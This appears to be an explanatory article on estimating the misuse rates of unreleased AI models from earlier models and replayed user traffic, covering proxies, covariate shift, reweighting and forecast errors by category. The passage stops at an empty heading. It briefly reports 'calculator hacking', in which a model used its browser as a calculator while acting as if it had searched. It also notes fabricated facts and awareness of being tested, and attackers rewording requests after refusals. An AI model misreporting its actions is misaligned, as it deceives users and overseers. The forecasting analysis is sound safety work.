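# Estimating the misuse risk of unreleased AI models from earlier models and their users

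## What is being predicted, and from what?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to reply to whatever a user types. Most requests to a service such as ChatGPT are harmless, but a few seek help with something harmful, such as planning a violent crime or writing propaganda for an extremist group, and the model sometimes complies. After releasing a model, a developer can sample real conversations and count these harmful replies. But the developer has to decide whether to release the model before it has any users, when there are no real conversations to sample.

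So developers estimate the misuse risk of an unreleased model, the *target model*, from something they have already measured. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) separates two goals that pre-release tests have usually mixed together. One is to stress-test a model in situations that rarely arise. The other is to predict how often it will misbehave once ordinary people use it, which is a forecasting problem because developers can learn the right answer some weeks after release.

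### Frequency, capability and harm

"Risk" can mean any of three quantities that are easily confused. Frequency is how often the model gives its actual users a harmful answer. Capability for misuse is how dangerous the model's most dangerous answer would be. Harm is the resulting damage in the world.

Suppose one model's only harmful answers are crude insults, which it gives once in a thousand replies, and another's are working instructions for making a pathogen, which it gives once in a million. The first model gives harmful answers a thousand times more often, but hardly anyone would call it more dangerous.

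Real models show a milder version of the same split. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve commercial models chemical and biological questions, and measured separately how often each model complied and how usable its answers were when it did. The models that best resisted sustained pressure did not give less usable answers when they did comply. Over 41 months of releases, resistance to pressure changed in different directions across model families, while the severity of the answers given by models that complied stayed within an 8.6-point range. These scores are useful for little beyond ranking models, because the automated judge rated harm 18.4 points higher than three human experts did on a 100-point scale.

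Researchers often use "propensity" for how often a model behaves in a given way. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit in completing them. The two were only weakly related in *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of models acting with tools, where the correlation between a model's general capability rating and its safety score was about 0.10. The benchmark differs from ordinary chat, so it doesn't settle whether developers can predict misuse rates from capability, which they measure early and thoroughly. But it gives no support to the idea that a stronger model must comply more often, or less often. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also treats propensity as something to assess separately when estimating the likelihood of harm, and it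 warns that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

Developers run safety tests and capability tests under different settings. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) for an August update, OpenAI describes running its safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort available to users, because the vast majority of use looks like that. It ran its capability tests at maximum effort to find an upper bound. Similarly, for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the outside biosecurity group SecureBio tested the model with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, so that it could probe further into what the model could do. Results from such a test don't show how often misuse would occur.

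Jin and colleagues point out that a dangerous capability leads to harm only in combination with the deployment environment, the user's intent and any filtering of the output. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes severe harm as the end of a chain of successful steps, with safeguards along the whole chain. A harmful answer is one such step, so getting from a count of harmful answers to an amount of harm takes further estimates, including the model's uplift, which is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available means.

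### A borrowed model or borrowed users

A developer can get indirect evidence about the target model by measuring another model, or by measuring the target model on conversations that other people had.

A *proxy model* is an earlier, smaller or otherwise related model whose measured risk the developer uses to estimate the target model's. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it also offered GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same underlying model with extra parallel computation while it answers. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately only where it judges that the extra computation could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. This is close to the best case for using a proxy, because both products are built on the same model.

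*Proxy traffic* is a set of conversations, from other users or from an earlier period, that stands in for the target model's future use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the final reply in each, and counted the harmful replies. This procedure is called deployment simulation. It tested the target model itself, so only the traffic was a proxy. The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvements, and those involving media other than text were excluded.

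Proxy traffic can come from much older models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the main study of such forecasts, also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The forecast that takes the least work uses the preceding model and its users as stand-ins for the new ones, and predicts that the rates measured for that model will stay the same.

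A proxy model may answer the same question differently than the target model would, and proxy traffic may lack questions that the target model's users will ask.

### How a rate comes about

To forecast misuse, a developer must define what to count. A *category* is a class of harmful output that the developer counts separately. Williams and colleagues tracked twenty categories. "Extremism", for instance, covers praise, propaganda, recruitment or assistance for extremist causes, and "violent wrongdoing" covers compliance with requests about violent harm or related crimes. Developers choose the boundaries between categories and can change them. By July 2026, OpenAI had merged "hate" and "harassment" into one test and renamed "violence" to "gore". A forecast for hate alone would be hard to check against a merged count.

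People cannot read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so the developer uses a *grader*, a model that labels whether a reply falls in a given category. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort for their graders, which labelled only the last reply in each conversation.

Graders make mistakes, which distort the measured rates of rare categories most. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 20,000 would add 5 false alarms per 100,000 replies, more than the entire measured rate of extremism for GPT-5.4 (4.6 per 100,000). In one real case, GPT-5.5 appeared to get worse on one of OpenAI's hate tests, but OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

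The *realised rate* is the share of a model's replies that a grader flags in a category, which the developer measures after release and usually reports per 100,000 replies ("assistant turns"). For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 conversations from two weeks of March 2026, so the extremism rate of 4.6 is based on roughly 32 flagged replies. Because the rate counts replies rather than people, it would be the same whether one persistent user received thirty flagged replies or thirty people received one each.

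A *model-level rate* counts harmful replies by the model alone, before filters and account bans act. OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns, or 56 per 100,000, would potentially violate its harassment policy at this level, and it expected a lower rate in production because of its other safeguards. Comparing a model-level prediction with a count taken after filtering would make even a perfect prediction look too high.

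These numbers also depend on the procedure that produced them. Three months after that estimate, OpenAI estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's harassment rate at about 8.6 per 100,000. The sixfold drop almost certainly doesn't reflect a real improvement of that size, because when OpenAI simulated both models with its July pipeline, harassment was not among the categories that changed significantly. OpenAI had changed the pipeline so much since April that it could not fairly check its April estimates against what happened.

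To judge a forecast one needs a measure of how far off it was. The *factor error* is the larger of the predicted and realised rates divided by the smaller:

factor error = max(predicted ÷ realised, realised ÷ predicted)

If a developer predicts 12 per 100,000 and later measures 24, the factor error is 2×, the same as if it had predicted 24 and measured 12. A perfect forecast has a factor error of 1×.

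Forecast error is better measured as a ratio than as a difference because rates vary so much between categories. A forecast that is too high by 5 per 100,000 would be off by a factor of 1.05 for GPT-5.4's sexual content, where the true rate is 110.2 per 100,000, but by a factor of 2.1 for extremism. Ratios don't work when a count is zero, so Williams and colleagues calculate the rate for K flagged replies in N turns as (K + ½)/(N + 1) instead of K/N. A category with no flagged replies in 200,000 turns then has a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

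The measure treats underestimates and overestimates alike, although only an underestimate lets an unexpected problem through to the public. For a release decision, the direction of the error matters as well as its size.

### Why ordinary safety tests do not give rates

Prediction is still necessary even though system cards are full of failure percentages, because those percentages come mostly from prompts chosen for being hard. OpenAI's standard set, its *challenging prompts*, consists of real user conversations built around cases where its existing models were not yet responding well. OpenAI has said repeatedly in its system cards, most recently in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the error rates on this set are not representative of average production traffic.

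The overall rate of harmful replies is the share of hard prompts in real traffic times the failure rate on them, plus the same product for all other prompts. A test on hard prompts measures only the failure rate on those prompts. If a model fails on 10% of them and they make up one message in 10,000, they contribute 1 harmful reply per 100,000 messages. If they make up one message in 100, they contribute 100 per 100,000.

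Williams and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.1 show that the conversion from test failure rate to real-use failure rate varies by category, whereas a constant conversion would have been manageable. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the failure rate on the test divided by the rate in real use.

| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Realised rate per 100,000 turns | Test rate ÷ realised rate |
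|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 29.4% | 70.4 | about 420 |
| Hate | 15.9% | 38.0 | about 420 |
| Violence | 14.5% | 11.3 | about 1,280 |
| Self-harm | 7.2% | 5.5 | about 1,310 |
| Sexual content | 6.6% | 53.0 | about 125 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 2.0 | 0 |

In the test, the failure rate for graphic violence was more than twice that for sexual content, but in real use sexual content appeared nearly five times as often as graphic violence. The test found no failures for extremism, but users still got extremist replies.

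Differences in wording are another source of error. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a query without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A result on one phrasing is therefore weak evidence about the many phrasings that users will try.

Changes in test scores also do not reliably carry over to actual use. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with policy in 90.1% of its replies on a test in which simulated users press the model about self-harm, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses when it tried the new model in online experiments, and said it would investigate the disparity.

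Hard prompts are still useful for finding out whether a failure is possible, and there may be little other evidence about very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages.

### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is when a user seeks something harmful and the model provides it, while misalignment is when the model misbehaves without being asked. The same event can have either cause. OpenAI classes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its first model at the highest level of cyber capability in its risk framework. It strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, in its words, "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". The card's deployment simulation, which used more than 54,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, covers only misalignment. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious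 misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but this result doesn't show how often outsiders will ask Astra to attack something and succeed.

The rates being forecast can change because of the users or because of the model. The rate of violent wrongdoing can rise because more people ask for it, even if the model stays the same. "Calculator hacking", a behavior that appeared with GPT-5.1, came from the model. Without any user asking for it, the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

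Of the twenty categories that Williams and colleagues study, eleven are disallowed content and nine concern misalignment or the model's awareness of being tested. Not all of the eleven are misuse in the strict sense. One covers replies that reinforce a user's delusions and another covers replies that encourage emotional dependence, and the user doesn't have to be seeking anything harmful in either case.

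Any overall figure reflects misalignment as well as misuse. For GPT-5.4, the nine misalignment and awareness categories add up to about 1,133 flags per 100,000 turns and the eleven disallowed-content categories to about 312, ignoring any overlap. Fabricated facts alone account for 322, more than all the disallowed content combined. An average error across the twenty categories counts each one equally, but nearly half of them still concern misalignment or awareness, so anyone who wants to know about misuse has to read the results category by category.

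## What must hold for a risk estimate to carry over to a new model?

The rate of harmful replies in a category is an average over everything that users send. A *prefix* is a conversation up to and including a user's message, with the model's reply removed. Each prefix has a frequency, which is its share of all the messages the model answers, and an *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model replies harmfully when it answers that prefix once. Multiplying the two and adding up the products gives the rate:

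rate = sum over all prefixes of (frequency × elicitation probability)

The frequencies depend on the users, and the elicitation probabilities depend on the model. Before release, a developer can estimate the elicitation probabilities by running the target model but must get the frequencies from another source.

### Four things that have to match

A risk estimate based on a proxy model and its users carries over to the target model if four conditions hold. Users must send similar prompts in similar proportions. The target model must answer those prompts as the proxy model did, unless the developer has tested the target model itself. Both models must have the same tools and settings. A model that can search the web may find instructions it could not recall, and a standing instruction from the developer may make it refuse. The developer must also count harmful replies the same way before and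 after release.

A grader's mistakes can distort a comparison between two models even when the same grader scores both. Suppose a grader catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5 harmless ones per 100,000 replies. It would report a true rate of 10 per 100,000 as 13, and a true rate of 30 as 29, so a threefold rise would look like a 2.2-fold rise. The grader may also make different mistakes on a new model that words its replies differently.

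Every proxy needs consistent measurement. They differ in what else the developer has to assume:

| Proxy | Prompts | Model's behaviour | Tools and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last model's measured rates | Same as before | Same as before | Same as before |
| Tests on a related model | Test prompts resemble future use | Both models answer alike | Test resembles the live service |
| Recent conversations, with new replies from the target model | Same as before | No assumption | Simulation resembles the live service |
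| Public conversations, with new replies from the target model | Other people's use resembles future use | No assumption | Simulation resembles the live service |
| Challenging prompts | A stable link between failures on hard prompts and failures in ordinary use | No assumption on the prompts tested | Test resembles the live service |

Replaying old conversations therefore avoids having to assume how the new model will behave, but it requires imitating the live service. The last model's rates come directly from a live service, but they contain no information about how the new model behaves.

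### When the mix of requests changes

Suppose that 1% of old traffic consists of cyber requests, meaning requests for help with breaking into or defending computer systems. The new model answers 1% of them harmfully, and it fails on other requests once in 100,000. A developer who tests the new model on old traffic will forecast

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 = 0.00011, or about 11 per 100,000.

After release, people discover that the model is better at this work, and cyber requests grow to 3% of traffic. The realised rate is

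0.03 × 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.00001 = 0.00031, or about 31 per 100,000.

The forecast is off by a factor of 2.8×, even though the model answers each kind of request exactly as it did in testing.

Statisticians call this situation covariate shift, following Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The frequencies of the inputs change, but the chance of each outcome given the input stays the same. In most applications, the second condition is a substantial assumption. Here it is nearly guaranteed if the developer tests the target model itself, because the model produces its reply from the prefix and the settings. The developer still doesn't know how often each input will occur.

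The standard remedy is importance weighting, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also traces to Shimodaira. The analyst multiplies each old observation by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one:

weight = frequency in new traffic ÷ frequency in old traffic

In the example, each cyber request gets a weight of 3 and every other request a weight of 0.97 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.98. The weighted forecast is 31 per 100,000, which is correct.

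To calculate those weights, though, the developer had to know that the new share would be 3%. In the textbook version of the problem, the analyst has a sample of the new inputs and lacks only the outcomes, but a developer has neither before release. If it guesses that cyber requests will make up 2% of the total, it will forecast 21 per 100,000, and if it guesses 5%, it will forecast 51. Reweighting therefore replaces the problem of forecasting the rate with the problem of forecasting the share. This helps somewhat, since the developer may have evidence about demand for cyber help, but it can't calculate the correction from old traffic alone.

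One accurate forecast is weak evidence that the next will be accurate, because a forecast can also be right when its assumptions are wrong. Suppose the old model had answered 3% of cyber requests harmfully, when they made up 1% of traffic. Its overall rate of harmful answers would also have been about 31 per 100,000. A developer who predicted no change would have been almost exactly right, even though the new model answers cyber requests harmfully a third as often and such requests make up three times as much of its traffic.

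### The same label can cover different requests

The weights in the example apply to two broad classes of request rather than to individual prefixes. Survey statisticians call this method post-stratification. They measure the rate within each class, then average the rates, weighting each by its class's share of the target population.

A risk estimate carries over to a new model only if the rate within each class stays the same. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, examine when researchers may assume this. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older, so researchers might estimate the effect there by weighting the age-specific effects by New York's age distribution. Demographers have made adjustments of this kind for a century, but Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the method assumes, without justification,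 that the effect at a given age is the same in both cities.

They then suppose that the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency doesn't influence the treatment's effect, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers differ in proficiency because they are older, the researchers have to adjust the Los Angeles result. If ages are distributed the same way in both cities and New Yorkers learn the language earlier, the result applies unchanged, and adjusting it would introduce an error. The recorded data can look identical in both cases.

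A label such as "cyber", like language proficiency, is correlated with what matters, which is what the person wants and how they ask for it. Suppose again that the cyber share rises from 1% to 3%, but the extra requests come from determined attackers, and the model answers 2% of those extra requests harmfully. The actual rate of harmful answers is then about 51 per 100,000 requests, but a developer who knew the new share exactly and reweighted by it would still forecast 31.

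The developer could also reweight when it shouldn't. It might update the program that sorts requests by topic, and the new version might label 3% of the same traffic as cyber. The users haven't changed and the rate is still 11 per 100,000, but reweighting would raise the forecast to 31.

Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that the right adjustment depends on what caused the populations to differ, which cannot be determined from the statistics alone. They propose drawing a diagram of causes and marking every point where the two populations might differ. Each unmarked point is an explicit assumption that the populations are alike there. They complain that researchers ordinarily "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A developer who reweights by topic is assuming that the people who raise each topic are the same as before, and could state that assumption next to the forecast.

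In another of their examples, the researchers adjust for something that the treatment affects, which requires another formula. Conversations have this feature because a user's third message depends on the model's first two replies. A prefix from old traffic therefore partly records how the old model behaved. If the old model refused and the user rephrased, the prefix contains both the refusal and the rephrasing, even though the new model might not have refused. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that regenerating only the last reply may miss how users adapt to the new model's replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, which suggests that the problem is small for typical traffic.

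### Requests that never occurred

Importance weighting also requires *overlap*, meaning that every kind of input in the new population must also have occurred in the old one. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states this as a condition for the method. If a kind of request never occurred in the proxy traffic, calculating its weight would mean dividing by its old frequency, which is zero. The developer also has no reply to reweight, however well it knows the new frequencies.

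Exact overlap almost never holds for conversations, because people rarely type the same long exchange twice. The developer has to assume that new prefixes resemble old ones closely enough that the model responds to them similarly on average. This is a demanding assumption, because Angell and colleagues found that a harmless-looking change of wording can shift the chance of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. The old traffic therefore has to cover the same topics in a similar range of wordings.

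Overlap fails most clearly when the target model has new features. If it can operate a user's computer and its predecessor couldn't, old conversations will contain few or no requests to misuse that ability. Williams and colleagues note that even oversampling suspicious conversations would not help when old prefixes do not sufficiently elicit the new risk.

The choice of traffic can also leave gaps. The study's ChatGPT data exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and all use through OpenAI's programming interface or its coding product, Codex. Someone seeking help with an attack might well prefer one of those routes. The developer couldn't detect the gap by checking the forecast against later traffic with the same exclusions, because both would lack those requests.

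Having very few old examples of a kind of request is almost as much of a problem as having none. Suppose a kind of request makes up 1 in 100,000 old messages and will make up 1 in 1,000 new ones, so each old example gets a weight of 100. A sample of 200,000 old messages would contain about two such requests. Each harmful reply to one of them would add 50 per 100,000 to the forecast, so these requests could contribute 0, 50 or 100 per 100,000, depending on two replies.

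Shimodaira's partial remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half would turn the weight of 100 into 10, so each harmful reply would add only 5 per 100,000. This makes the forecast steadier, but too low if the requests do become a hundred times more common. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on unknown features of the problem, including how severe the shift is. Much of the theory also leaves out this case. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that a large part of existing work assumes either that the weights have an upper limit or that the analyst knows them exactly.

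### Users who respond to the model

Releasing a new model often causes the change in traffic. The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in the 1970s, when forecasters fitted equations to past economic data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, he objected that these equations summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy they expect. A new policy therefore changes the equations used to predict its effects. In a popular illustration, nobody has ever robbed the US gold depository at Fort Knox, but this doesn't show that its guards are unnecessary, because removing them would change robbers' decisions.

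Old traffic is limited evidence because it records what people asked of a model with certain abilities and safeguards. If few people asked that model to write working attack software, users may have had little interest in attacks, or they may have found that the model was bad at writing it.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put the idea into mathematical form by letting the data depend on which model its owner releases. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the resulting risk into two parts, which for a misuse rate read:

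realised rate = new model's rate on old traffic + change in that rate caused by the new traffic

In the cyber example, the equation is 31 = 11 + 20. It is true by definition, as the paper acknowledges, but it separates the 11 that a developer can measure before release from the 20 that the developer can't.

The forecast can also affect the outcome, because the developer may act on it. A developer that forecasts a high rate of cyber misuse may retrain the model or restrict access before release. The actual rate will then be lower than the forecast, even though the forecast was sound for the model tested. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a similar example, in which a traffic service predicts an empty road and drivers then fill it.

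All users respond to a new model to some extent, but people with harmful aims have particular reasons to. Switching to the most capable model does little for someone who wants a dinner recipe but could greatly help someone who wants to break into a company's network. Each improvement in a dangerous skill may therefore attract the people whose requests count towards the misuse rate.

They also have reason to try again after a refusal. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo et al., 2015) analyses a game in which one player publishes a rule for sorting people and the other alters their own details, with some effort or expense, to get a better result. A model that refuses some requests is in a similar position to the first player, and rewording a request takes very little effort. If the target model refuses an old prompt in a replay, the developer records a safe reply, but a real attacker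 might send five more versions, each adding another dangerous request to the traffic and another chance of a harmful answer.

Banning someone removes their later requests from the earlier model's traffic, but the person may open another account or move to another company's model. A developer that samples traffic just after a wave of bans may therefore underestimate demand for misuse. A competitor's bans could also raise a model's misuse rate even if its own developer has changed nothing.

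These arguments are based on incentives. Hardt and colleagues prove results about an abstract game and do not observe misusers, so we cannot use their theory to estimate how many people behave this way or how quickly.

A natural reply is that most traffic changes slowly between closely spaced releases. Lucas similarly conceded that he expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, which is why the forecasters he criticised could still do well over short periods. Perdomo and colleagues' theory makes a related assumption, that similar models lead to similar data.

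There is some evidence that a risk estimate can carry over to a new model. The models that Williams and colleagues studied were released roughly one to three months apart, and they estimate that if they had imitated the live service perfectly, no error in the GPT-5.4 forecast would have exceeded about 2.5×. In the typical category, rates varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. In the categories that varied most, rates varied more between models, and changes to OpenAI's standing instructions also affected the comparison.

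This is reassuring for categories such as hate or sexual content, where a somewhat more capable model gives misusers little that the previous one didn't. It is much less reassuring for cyber attacks, which were not among the twenty categories. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model lets people do.

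A rare category of requests can also change quickly while the traffic as a whole changes slowly. In the cyber example, only 2 in every 100 requests moved from one class to the other, which few people would notice in a summary of what users talk about. The overall failure rate still nearly tripled, because the model fails a thousand times more often on requests in the second class. A developer that expects its new model to be much better at some dangerous task could therefore forecast the rate for several possible shares of such requests. In the cyber example, shares of 1%, 3% and 5% give rates of 11, 31 and 51 per 100,000.

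## How well does the last model's rate in each category predict the next one's?

The previous-rate forecast for each category is the preceding model's rate. Williams and colleagues give realised rates for GPT-5 Thinking and its successors GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 Thinking (there is no GPT-5.3 Thinking), so we can check how accurate the forecast would have been for three releases. The table shows rates per 100,000 assistant turns in the nine disallowed-content categories that OpenAI also tests with challenging prompts.

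| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
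| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Sum | 194.8 | 232.9 | 225.0 | 274.2 |

If a developer predicts that a category's rate will stay the same, the factor error is the factor by which the rate changes. Across the 27 changes in the table, the median error is about 1.5×, and 19 are below 2×. That is respectable for a forecast made without testing the new model.

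The last model's rate predicts the next one's much better in some categories than in others. The self-harm rate never changed by more than a factor of 1.4 from one model to the next. The rates for extremism and hate changed by more than a factor of 2 at every release, and they account for six of the eight errors above 2×. In six of those eight cases the rate rose, so the forecast was too low, which is more dangerous than a forecast that is too high.

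The largest error, 17.9× for extremism at the release of GPT-5.1, is weak evidence of a real change because GPT-5's rate can hardly represent more than a few flagged replies. That rate is 0.1 per 100,000, or one reply in a million. Williams and colleagues list about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5, and a single flagged reply in 200,000 would already give a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, so the published rate must come from a larger count of turns. The later rise from 0.8 to 4.6 is better evidence, since GPT-5.4's rate reflects about 32 flagged replies.

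### One multiplier for every category

A developer could also scale every category's forecast by an estimate of how much safer or less safe the new model is overall. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the sum of the nine rates rose by 20%, though this sum may count some replies twice because categories can overlap. The rate for hate rose by a factor of 3.3, while the rate for violent wrongdoing fell by a factor of 1.8. A developer who knew the overall change in advance and raised every forecast by 20% would have been closer in five categories and further off in four.

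At the next release the sum fell by only 3%, but the rate for hate fell by more than half and the rate for sexual content rose by two thirds. From its simulations, OpenAI similarly predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content on average as GPT-5.5, but 40% more sexual content and roughly 40% fewer harmful mental-health replies.

The sum also mostly reflects the two most common categories, harassment and sexual content, which make up 63% of it for GPT-5.4. Extremism makes up less than 2%, so if it became ten times as common and nothing else changed, the sum would rise by only 15%.

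### Extending the trend

Another way to forecast is to assume that the latest change will continue. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the rate for hate fell from 38.0 to 17.8, or to 0.47 times its earlier level. If it had fallen by the same proportion again, the rate for GPT-5.4 would have been about 8. (Subtracting the same amount again would have given a negative rate.) The realised rate was 39.0, so extending the trend would have been off by a factor of 4.7, compared with 2.2 for predicting no change from 17.8.

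A trend needs two earlier models, so the table allows eighteen forecasts that extend a trend, nine for GPT-5.2 and nine for GPT-5.4. Fourteen of them would have been further off than predicting no change. In eleven of the eighteen, the rate reversed direction.

Given these reversals, the average of all earlier models might be a better guide than the latest one. Averaging would be better if each category's rate scattered randomly around a fixed level, in which case it would reverse direction about two thirds of the time. If each change were instead independent of the one before, the rate would reverse about half the time, and the latest rate would be the better guide. The rate reversed in eleven of the eighteen cases, or 61%, which is consistent with either explanation. The average comes closer than the latest rate in eight of the eighteen cases, which is also inconclusive. These cases are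 weaker evidence than eighteen independent ones would be, because one change to a model can shift several categories together.

### Variation under a single model

Prediction is difficult partly because a model doesn't have one fixed rate in each category. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates, leaving out weeks with unusually small samples, and found that the typical category varies more under one model than between neighbouring models.

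Williams and colleagues name other adjustments during deployment as confounders, besides the changes to OpenAI's standing instructions. A weekly jump may therefore reflect something OpenAI changed rather than a change in what users asked for. They also had to leave GPT-5.4 out of the weekly analysis because its data covered too short a period. Weekly samples are small, so some of the variation must be chance. If a sample of 200,000 turns covers ten weeks, a category with a rate of 5 per 100,000 produces about one flagged reply a week, and its weekly rate will fluctuate even if nothing changes.

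Still, the result suggests that rates become less predictive as they age. GPT-5.2's rates came from conversations between 11 December and 31 January, and the measurement of GPT-5.4 began nearly six weeks after that, on 12 March. The authors had used long windows to cover more kinds of conversation and even out seasonal changes, but they now suspect that the most recent data would have predicted better. For a rare category, though, a shorter window means fewer flagged replies to count.

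The rate reported for the previous model can differ between documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) gives percentages for GPT-5.2 that work out at 27.1 hateful replies and 59.5 replies with disallowed sexual content per 100,000. Williams and colleagues later reported 17.8 and 88.7 for the same model. The two figures for harassment are almost identical, at 55.9 and 56.0. The card states that the traffic and OpenAI's processing and evaluation pipelines drift over time.

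These differences are as large as many of the changes between models. The previous-rate forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by 2.2× on hate and 1.2× on sexual content when it started from the later figures. It would have been off by 1.4× on hate and 1.9× on sexual content if it had started from the card's figures.

### Adjusting the forecast with test scores

None of these forecasts uses any information about the new model, although the developer has some before release. In particular, it knows how often the model fails on challenging prompts in each category. Williams and colleagues tried to convert those failure rates into real-world rates with an equation of this form:

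log(realised rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

Doubling the failures on the test doubles the predicted rate in real use if α is 1, and makes no difference if α is 0. The constant β sets the general level. Both were fitted separately for each category, using GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.4's test score was then put in. Each line therefore has two adjustable numbers and only three points to fit. A line can pass exactly through any two points with different test scores, so only one point is left to show whether the relationship is real.

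The table compares the results with the previous-rate forecast. The factor errors of the test-based forecast come from the published, rounded rates.

| Category | Forecast from last rate | Forecast from test scores | Realised rate | Error, last rate | Error, test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 2.0× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 63.4 | 1.1× | 1.3× |
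| Hate | 17.8 | 18.6 | 39.0 | 2.2× | 2.1× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 1.6× | 1.5× |
| Violence | 11.4 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 6.6 | 12.3 | 1.7× | 1.9× |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 0.7 | 11.4 | 1.2× | 16× |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 5.6× | over 30× |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.4× | 1.2× |

The test scores slightly improved the forecast in four categories but made it useless in two others. Williams and colleagues found an error in their original fit and corrected it after seeing the outcomes. The correction improved the test-based forecasts, but these misses remained.

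For non-violent wrongdoing, the three earlier models had failure rates of 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7%, and GPT-5.4 had no failures. Because zero has no logarithm, the method adds half a failure to each count. Judging from the forecast of 0.7, this turned GPT-5.4's zero into roughly 0.15%, about a fiftieth of GPT-5.2's failure rate. That was far below any score used to fit the line, which predicted that harmful replies would almost disappear in real use, but they barely declined.

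The prediction for sexual content was wrong for a different reason. Among the three earlier models, those that failed the test more often produced less disallowed sexual content in real use, so the fitted α is negative, at about −1. GPT-5.4 failed more often than GPT-5.2 (6.7% against 3.9%), so the equation predicted that the rate of disallowed sexual content in real use would fall, but it rose. Violent wrongdoing also has a negative α. Failing a safety test is unlikely to make a model safer, so these slopes probably arose by chance from fitting only three models. For extremism, no model had failed any test prompt, so there were no failures to learn from.

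Comparing the test scores of successive models correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 16 of the 27 cases, and in 7 of the 13 where the realised rate changed by at least 1.5×. These counts treat the three ties for extremism as misses. Without the ties, the test scores were right for 7 of the 10 larger changes, which is only slightly better than guessing.

The reported score for the same model can also change from one card to the next. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 failed on 16.3% of the non-violent wrongdoing prompts, but in April it reported 1.0%. GPT-5.2's failure rate on hate rose from 2.1% to 7.3% between the two cards, while GPT-5.4's stayed at 5.7%, so GPT-5.4 looks worse than GPT-5.2 on hate in the March card but better in the April card. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models and that the tests vary somewhat.

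Harder tests don't necessarily improve the prediction. OpenAI also tests for encouragement of emotional dependence, using simulated users who press the model over a long conversation. The share of replies that complied with policy rose from 95.3% for GPT-5.2 to 98.5% for GPT-5.4, but in real use the rate of replies that broke the policy also rose, from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000.

### The cost of finer categories

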